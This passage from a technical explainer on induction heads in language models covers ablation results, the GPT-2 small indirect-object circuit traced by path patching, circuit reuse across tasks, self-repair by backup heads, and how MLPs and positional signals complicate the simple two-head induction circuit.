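The effect is large in both instruction-tuned models, but the results for the base models are noisier. Removing 25 random heads from base Llama had a slightly larger effect than removing 25 induction heads, leaving a probability of 0.46 compared with 0.54. The results also vary widely across the 50 prompts. When Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 random heads from instruction-tuned Qwen, recall fell to zero, so removing that many heads may simply break the model.

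Their control is also weaker than Crosbie and Shutova's, because they chose random heads from outside the 300 with the highest prefix-matching scores but did not match the layers. They also didn't exclude function-vector heads from removal. Fifty heads is about 5% of Llama's total, which is roughly where function-vector heads begin to appear in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied. Some of the lost recall could therefore come from the model failing to identify the task as copying the list.

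Another experiment by Bajaj and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the model no examples. They showed it 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. Averaged over 5,000 random orders, base Gemma gives that word a probability of about 7%. Base Llama gives it only 0.1%, less than the 0.2% expected from guessing evenly among the 500 words. A single repeated word is apparently not enough to make Llama continue the list from there.

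Removing 100 induction heads lowers the probability in base Gemma to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads also lowers it, to 0.5%. The evidence is clearer in instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probability starts at about 4%, falls to 1.4% without the induction heads, and rises to 6.9% without the random ones. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads may normally work against copying, so removing them makes the model more likely to continue the list.

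## GPT-2 small: induction heads inside the circuit for indirect objects

Ablation can show that a task depends on induction heads, but finding out what the heads contribute requires tracing which later components use their output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, four of them induction heads. The induction heads' output carries the information that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared, but does not supply "Mary". Later heads use this information to avoid copying "John".

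GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as likely as the repeated name.

### Path patching

Path patching isolates the effect of one head (the sender) on one later input (the receiver), such as another head's query or the final logits.

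Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with another from the same template that had three unrelated names, for example "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so the heads' outputs lack the information that the task requires. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the second sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Save the receiver's new input.
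3. Run the original sentence once more with that saved input at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

The fall in the logit difference measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters. Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that most affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the start of the model.

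### From the first "John" to "Mary"

The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it. Head 4.11 means head 11 in layer 4, with both numbers counted from zero.

At "went", the previous-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about it. At the second "John", the induction heads match that information and attend to "went", as in the two-layer model. Duplicate-token heads do a similar job more directly by attending from the second "John" to the first.

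At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend mainly to the second "John". They move what the induction and duplicate-token heads wrote there into the queries of the name movers. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and this addition to their queries makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

| Heads | Labels | Attend from | Attend to | Logit difference without them |
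|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | 0.24 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | 2.11 |

The last column gives the logit difference when each group is mean-ablated and the circuit runs without the model's other heads. The intact circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1, and ablating the induction heads removes roughly two thirds of it. Restoring head 5.5 alone raises the value from 0.97 to 2.12. Ablating the name movers reduces the logit difference less because the circuit also includes eight backup heads that take over from them. The remaining two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer by lowering the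 logits of the names they attend to.

An induction head that copied in the usual way would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which wouldn't help the model predict "Mary" four words later. To find out what the heads do instead, Wang and colleagues changed the position and the identity of the repeated name separately.

They first tested the S-inhibition heads by swapping the names in the first clause to give "When John and Mary went to the store". The repeated name is the same but first appears earlier. Replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on such sentences lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Using outputs from sentences with random names in the original positions lowered it only to 2.45. The heads' outputs therefore carry information about both the repeated name and its position, but position matters more.

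The contrast is sharper for the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing the position in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that the same change caused in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name caused less than 8%. These heads therefore supply the location of the earlier "John" rather than the word itself. The location is probably relative, since lengthening the text before the first name barely changed the S-inhibition heads' effect.

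Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads by the usual behavioural test. On a sequence of 100 random tokens shown twice, both were among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that did most to promote the right next token. So the same heads can copy in one text and mark a position in another. Wang and colleagues call 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads because their attention is weaker or more spread out. Head 5.8, for example, puts less than 10% of its attention on "went".

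Path patching also gives some evidence that these heads work like the ones in the two-layer model. The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects on the induction heads' keys, and no head had a significant effect on their queries. But Wang and colleagues did not check the mechanism in the weights or work out how a head that attends to "went" produces a signal about position.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

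Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when all other heads are mean-ablated. The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 lower than the whole model's, or 87% of it. The MLPs stay active in this test, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism if the model has two groups of heads that can each do the task alone. A simpler circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full 26-head circuit. A complete circuit should also keep matching the model when researchers remove the same heads from both. The 26-head circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but failed when an algorithm searched for the combinations that caused the largest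 mismatch. The mismatch reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The paper lists four of these combinations, and each includes at least one induction head and one previous-token head. The model may therefore detect the repeated name in other ways that the circuit leaves out.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to the result. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and some of the 26 heads contribute very little.

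### Repeated tests of the circuit

If the model works by detecting the repeated name and avoiding it, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day", which raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" again instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

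Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar prompts that repeat both names. The circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 compared with 2.12, because of how the test works. The test keeps the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads at the second "John" but replaces them with averages at the second "Mary", so the circuit receives the information that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is.

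When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", without adding any heads, the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, about 77% of the model's. In the full model, heads 5.5 and 5.9 respond about equally to both repeated names, while head 6.9 responds much more to "John".

The circuit also reproduces the model's right answers much more reliably than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues found 884 sentences out of 100,000 where GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one. The circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but it reproduced only 15% of the errors and ranked the right name higher in the other 85%.

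Zhang and colleagues then added 63 more combinations of head and position, which more than tripled the circuit's size. On new sentences, the circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, and agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. In 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the changed output of the S-inhibition heads was enough to make the original circuit choose the wrong name. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence, so the S-inhibition heads respond to more than the repeated name. When the added heads carried information about "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit gave the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases.

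The circuit may also combine several mechanisms, because Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the names in either order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For every head in a circuit, they looked for the earlier components whose contributions made the head attend where it did. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first.

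Name mover 9.9 was in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the right answer was the second name, one signal seemed to represent "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first name, the signals seemed to represent more general sentence structure. A language model generated these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

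### The same heads in a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They then used path patching on a seemingly unrelated task. After a solved example that shows the format, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a red cup, a green pen and a black bowl, and asks for the colour of one of them.

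Of the 32 important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) appear in both. The shared heads include induction head 9.3, duplicate-token head 6.4 and the main name movers, such as 15.14 and 16.15, which now copy colours. When the question mentions "pen" again, the induction and duplicate-token heads attend to its first mention or the token after it.

The same induction heads can help the model reject a word or select one, depending on how later heads use this information. In the sentence about Mary and John, it marks a name to avoid. In the colour task, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 use it to direct the movers towards the right answer. These three heads replace three S-inhibition heads and a head that lowers the logit of the wrong name.

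GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads were active but attending to the wrong places. They forced the three S-inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and the negative head (19.1) to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
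| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the first circuit. This is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads and mover heads work together in the same way in both tasks. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

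Induction heads also help GPT-2 medium complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Several of them attend from the final "17" to "32", the digits that followed "17" earlier. MLPs then use this information to favour numbers larger than 32 rather than copy it, because the war has to end later than it began. Three induction heads (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9) contribute to this task as well as to the other two tasks.

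### Circuits in larger models

Larger models may reuse exactly the same heads less often. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits in the name task with the ten in the colour task. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers in both tasks. The researchers did not trace these circuits back to the induction heads, so we don't know whether the same induction heads contribute to both tasks.

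*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes induction heads as a core component of many circuits. In larger models, some heads in this role do something more abstract than copying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applies path patching to Gemma-2-9B on sums whose answers are one too high, such as "1+1=3". After four examples, the model has to add one to the correct answer to a new sum, which it can't do by copying an earlier answer.

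The circuit includes six "function induction" heads, in layers 25 to 39, and eight previous-token heads, in layers 29 to 38. The arrangement resembles the two-layer circuit, except that the later heads carry over an operation instead of a token. The match isn't exact because the function induction head in layer 25 comes before all eight previous-token heads and can't use their output. The paper also reports heads for this task in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

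### What a role in a circuit adds to a score

Path patching shows which later components use a head's output and whether the answer depends on it, while a prefix-matching score doesn't. In GPT-2 small, three of the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores are apparently not among the circuit's induction heads, but head 5.9 is, despite its lower score. With the two negative heads removed, ablating 5.9 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33.

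A head's role in a circuit is more informative than its induction score, but it applies to one model and one kind of prompt. Even changing the order of two names can change the signals involved. Tracing a circuit also takes far more experiments than scoring heads, and it requires a task simple enough to have two clear competing answers.

Crosbie and Shutova's ablations on letter tasks in Llama-3-8B don't show whether the induction heads copied the right label or marked positions for other heads to use. The tasks are simple enough for path patching from those heads to the logits, and then to later heads' queries, keys and values, which could help distinguish the two.

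## Self-repair: when other components take over after an ablation

Removing the heads that supply a model's answer sometimes barely changes its output. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three of GPT-2 small's name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. The logit difference between the names fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, which researchers call self-repair. An ablation can therefore understate what a head does in the intact model, so a small effect from ablating induction heads doesn't prove that they are unimportant.

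### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, repeated their path patching, and identified the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. They called these backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of them behave much like name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

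*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) used zero ablation to measure the handover on similar sentences. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Whole model's logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

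Ablating the name movers removes their contribution of 2.52, but the model ends up only 0.28 worse off. The backup heads offset about 1.1 of the loss, and the other 133 heads offset slightly more. These others include heads 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to 10.7 and 11.10. These two heads suppress a name that the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "Mary". The backup heads instead respond because the name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the names, and the ablation removes that influence.

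Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the model depends on the backup heads' response. This drop is only about half of the 1.1 that the backup heads add, perhaps because other components compensate when the backup heads are held fixed.

### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, ignoring what later layers do with that output. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when researchers remove the head and let everything after it recompute. The two would be equal if no later component responded and the normalisation stayed the same.

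Suppose a head contributes 2 units to the right answer, but removing it costs only 0.8. Self-repair is then 1.2, or 60% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.8 - (-2) = 1.2$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The 1.2 might consist of 0.5 from later heads that now promote the token more, 0.4 from MLPs that now suppress it less, and 0.3 from normalisation.

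The formula measures net self-repair. If the net figure is 1.2, but some later components needed the head's output and now do 0.6 worse, others must have made up 1.8. The formula is also of little use for a head that works mainly through other heads, because it compares the head's total effect with its direct effect. In the sentence about Mary and John, the induction heads write their output at the second "John", not at the final "to", so their direct effect on the answer is zero.

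### How much larger models recover

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation), and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

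When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In their detailed examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution substantially, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs also helped. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The balance shifted with depth, so that by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from MLPs. (The paper also gives a figure of 92% for layer 23, but this is how much of the variation in later layers' response the lost direct effect explains, not how much of the loss they restore.)

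Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the model, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the reason GPT-2 small has backup heads. McGrath and colleagues suggest that components may sometimes fail during training even without dropout, which would favor a model that works without them, but they didn't test this.

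Because factual prompts are a narrow sample and a whole layer is a lot to remove, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and in Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied too much between heads and tokens to summarize as a single percentage. On some tokens, removing a head that promoted the right answer even raised that answer's logit.

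A few neurons often account for much of the MLPs' part in self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 8 in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate most are often ones that normally lower the correct token's logit, and they differ between prompts. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

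### Rescaling that looks like repair

Some self-repair happens without any component changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length, to keep its scale steady. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later heads or MLPs to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

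$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 2, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 2 = -1.74$. The formula for self-repair then gives 0.26, although nothing has taken over the head's work.

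This rescaling matters less when researchers measure the difference between two tokens' logits. Suppose an incorrect token has a logit of 13 and the head doesn't affect it. Rescaling raises that logit to 13.26. The correct token's logit also ends up at 13.26, so the difference is zero, as it would be without rescaling.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere in the paper they say it accounts for 30% of self-repair. For the head that contributes 2 and has self-repair of 1.2, rescaling would make up for 0.6 by the first description and 0.36 by the second. They also limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and say the 30% figure is evidence that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement of it.

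Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Their method probably explains some of the difference. They measured the gap between two answers, and they swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it. Such a swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

### Whether backup components switch on

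Ahmad and colleagues tested whether "backup" components do nothing until another component fails, as the name suggests. They had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the gap between the two answers. They changed the activations of these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later components responded, most of them single neurons or parts of a head's output.

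Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the main signal. As it weakened, 52 of them shifted towards the right answer and 16 shifted away from it. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensating components already counteract the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely removes that signal.

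They report the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects. Gong and colleagues found similar evidence when they scaled down the name movers a quarter at a time. After each step, they measured how much the logit difference fell when they also ablated a backup head. The average drop grew in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backup heads also contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda note that they copy names in other kinds of text. These heads therefore seem to become more active after an ablation rather than switch on.

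The evidence from larger models is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The response is proportional only while the main neurons stay within their normal range. Since those neurons are in MLPs, the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to losing its induction heads.

### Do induction heads have backups?

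Rushing and Nanda remark that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, but they call this anecdotal. They suggest the reason may be that a model needs these heads' functions on almost any text, so it has heads dedicated to them.

Results from GPT-2 small support the same conclusion. When Gong and colleagues removed the induction heads from the circuit for identifying indirect objects, the logit difference fell by 1.34, compared with 0.28 when they removed the name movers. The model therefore doesn't fully make up for the loss of the induction heads, but we can't calculate what share it does make up, because these heads have no direct effect on the answer.

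There is better evidence that several induction heads do the same work at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model in which many second-layer heads become induction heads. Removing any one of them except the strongest had almost no visible effect on the model's performance on the task. With all but one second-layer head turned off, the model did better the more strongly the remaining head showed the induction pattern.

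Accuracy can survive the loss of several heads even if no other head responds to the loss. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 units, and three induction heads supply 2 units each. Removing one head leaves a lead of 3, removing two leaves 1, and removing all three leaves −1. The model answers correctly until the third head is removed, although each removal lowers the lead by the full 2 units. The experiment measured task performance rather than logits, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from self-repair. The same uncertainty applies to the word-pair task on which Llama-3-8B lost little accuracy until Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 3% of heads.

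Researchers can tell these explanations apart by measuring the other heads' direct effects before and after the ablation. If the heads each produced part of the effect all along, their contributions should stay the same. If some heads are backups, their contributions should grow, and if the cause is rescaling, all contributions should grow by the same factor.

Gong and colleagues looked for backup induction heads in eight models from six families other than GPT-2. They removed the main induction heads, looked for other heads whose ablation now had a larger effect than before, and added these to the incomplete circuit. In all eight models, these heads completed the circuit better than random heads did. But in three, the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well, so many of the "backups" may be ordinary induction heads that were already active. The comparison also doesn't measure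 how much of the lost copying the backups restore.

### What this means for ablation evidence

A head whose removal has little effect may be idle, but it may also share its work with other heads, or later components may compensate for its loss. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models lose little few-shot accuracy without their induction heads. Shared work is less likely to explain this result, because they removed up to 20% of all heads at once, but MLPs or other heads may still have compensated.

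Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out when the model repairs part of the damage. That is reasonable when repair is modest and fairly even. But in GPT-2 small, removing the name movers does only about a fifth as much damage as removing the induction heads, even though the name movers supply nearly all of the answer. Ranking the two groups by ablation alone would badly underrate the name movers.

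A large effect can also be misleading, because an ablation may put the model in a state that no text would produce. Comparing with random heads doesn't fully rule this out, since the tested heads may have larger outputs, so that ablating them disturbs the model more.

Zero ablation is especially risky because it can add strong misleading information instead of removing information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. By Ahmad and colleagues' reasoning, setting it to 3 removes the difference between the two, and setting it to 2 reverses the signal. Setting it to 0 moves it three times as far from the midpoint of 3, in the "false" direction, as the false statement does.

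Mean and resample ablation usually stay closer to normal activations, but neither fully solves the problem. An average activation can be neutral over many prompts but far from neutral on a particular one. The result of resampling depends on which other prompt supplies the replacement, which is why McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives. Both methods can also cause rescaling. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Rescaling amplified the remaining contributions on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation.

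Researchers can prevent this by holding the normalisation at its original values. When Gong and colleagues did so in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their importance, so rescaling explains little of that increase. Holding the normalisation fixed removes only one source of self-repair, because heads and MLPs can still respond to the ablation.

Ablating groups of heads can reveal work they share. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Choosing the group is hard because the model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues showing that standard circuit searches can miss alternative paths. Chen and colleagues look for these paths both by damaging a normal run and by restoring parts of a damaged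 one.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, reduces the computation needed for the search by starting from a known set of important heads. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the known set intact and then with it ablated, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, it ranks a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. But the method only works if researchers already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started from three wrong heads whose ablation did about as much damage as ablating the name movers, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. Ablating larger groups of heads also pushes the model further from its normal states.

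Measuring a head's direct effect in the intact model avoids these disturbances, because nothing is removed for later components to compensate for. But it misses the head's effects through later layers, which could be most of what an induction head in the first half of a large model contributes. Later MLPs may also cancel part of the direct effect, so even a head with a large direct effect may not change the final prediction much.

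The pattern-preserving ablation that Olsson and colleagues used stops a backup head from compensating by attending somewhere new, but MLPs can still respond to the ablation.

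## GPT-2 and Pythia: what MLPs and positional signals add to the two-head circuit

An ablation can show that a model depends on an induction head, but not how the head finds the token it copies. In the two-layer circuit, a previous-token head marks "Dursley" as preceded by "Mrs", and the induction head uses that mark to find it. Heads in GPT-2 and Pythia could find "Dursley" in other ways, because these models have MLPs, more layers and different methods of representing position. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* warns that many people wrongly believe researchers have worked out the mechanism in larger models. Researchers have evidence about parts of it, but nobody seems to have traced a complete induction circuit through a model with MLPs.

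### How much the simple circuit explains in two layers

Even two-layer models without MLPs only partly follow the simple circuit. In his comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis used a simple attention rule to reproduce nearly all of the previous-token head's effect, but only about three quarters of the induction head's. He also found that the induction head's OV circuit does some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings, so its copying is slightly inexact.

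Scherlis tested where the heads attend, while Redwood's researchers tested which information they use, in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They ran a two-layer model on one text, but took every input that the simple circuit doesn't need from an unrelated text. For example, the induction heads' queries used the current token's starting vector from the first text, but the first-layer heads' outputs from the unrelated one.

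The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. Running both induction heads entirely on the unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of the increase disappeared as they let the heads use more of the right text.

| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
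| Also the typical output of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also a correction for same-token heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also a correction for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition helps because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so add a predictable, transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads apparently use this copy as well as the original. The last three tokens matter because the induction heads match longer sequences, such as "D" and "urs" before "ley".

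The previous-token head also doesn't always attend only to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, it partly skips them and attends from "ve" to "I".

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, ran a stricter test on what appears to be the same model. They included every token and counted any change in a token's loss as an error, so improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel damage on others. By this measure, the simple circuit explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding longer matches and the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 55.2%.

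Much of the remainder came from one head that continues repeated sequences but also attends to earlier words that are likely to recur, whatever the current token is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this second behavior parroting. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, for instance, his surname is a good guess in many places where no phrase is repeating. Allowing for parroting raised the explained share to 73.5%.

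The head's two jobs can also give conflicting predictions. The same article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", induction favours "Folk". When the researchers limited the head to the paths in their account, its induction weakened, so the model predicted "Jazz" better.

According to *some common confusion about induction heads*, the simple circuit is still probably the best description available if we can choose only one path each for the queries, keys and values. But if 16 heads in two layers use many other paths, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small probably do too.

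### Copying a position instead of a token

Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. In "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs", the words are at positions 1 to 5. At the second "Mrs", an early head attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position into the residual stream. The induction head's query shifts this position from 1 to 2, so the head attends to "Dursley". This mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head, and the early head's output feeds the induction head's query rather than its key (Q-composition instead of K-composition).

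One fixed matrix can do the shifting for every position if the model represents positions as points on a circle. Suppose position $j$ has the vector $p_j = (\cos j\theta, \sin j\theta)$, and the matrix $R$ rotates a vector by the angle $\theta$. The match between the shifted position $j$ and the key at position $k$ is then

$$p_k^T R\, p_j = \cos\big((k - j - 1)\theta\big)$$

which is largest at $k = j + 1$. With $\theta = 60°$ and $j = 1$, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so "Dursley" wins. A single circle with this angle repeats every six positions, so a longer text would need several circles with different angles. GPT-2 learns its position vectors from data, so they need not follow this formula exactly.

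This kind of pointer arithmetic requires position information that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, which puts that information in the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained supply positions only to the queries and keys, so the OV circuit has no position to read and the mechanism is ruled out. OPT adds position vectors as GPT-2 does, so OPT-66B could in principle use this mechanism.

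Pythia, Llama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score reflects the distance between two tokens, but the residual stream again contains no explicit position to copy. A rotary model could still reconstruct position. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10, and later layers could use that weight as a measure of position. The signal would be weak in long texts, because the weights at positions 500 and 501 are almost identical. Pointer arithmetic therefore seems less likely in rotary models, but there doesn't seem to be a published test.

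Even in GPT-2 the evidence is limited, since Olsson and colleagues name no heads and give no measurements. GPT-2 small does have suitable components. Its duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position. But Wang and colleagues traced four induction heads and found that their keys use information from previous-token heads, as in the two-layer circuit, and that no head significantly affected their queries. Other induction heads in GPT-2 may work differently. Researchers could test this by changing only the position that an early head copies and checking whether the induction head's attention moves with it.

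Positional signals can also help a head choose between several matches. If "Mrs" has appeared three times, the simple circuit gives the word after each occurrence the same score. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B give more weight to the most recent match, others give more weight to the earliest, and some use the token before the current one. Rotary encoding could provide the distance information, and using the preceding token resembles the longer matches in Redwood's model.

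### Why researchers can't multiply through an MLP

In an attention-only model, the key at "Dursley" depends on the sum of two vectors, the starting vector of "Dursley" and what the previous-token head copied from "Mrs". If $x_D$ and $x_M$ are the two words' starting vectors, the attention score from the second "Mrs" (before scaling) is

$$x_M^T W_{QK}\,(x_D + W_{OV}\,x_M) = x_M^T W_{QK}\,x_D + x_M^T W_{QK} W_{OV}\,x_M$$

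where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the induction head and $W_{OV}$ to the previous-token head. The last term is the match between the two copies of "Mrs". Its matrices are the same for every word, so researchers can multiply them once and check the whole vocabulary.

If an MLP comes between the two heads, the key also includes $\mathrm{MLP}(x_D + W_{OV}\,x_M)$, which can't be split into a separate part for each word. Suppose a neuron's input is 1 if the token is "Dursley", plus 1 if the previous token is "Mrs", minus 1, and the neuron outputs this total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is. To describe such neurons fully, researchers would have to consider pairs of tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 2.5 billion pairs. Each further layer adds more possible combinations.

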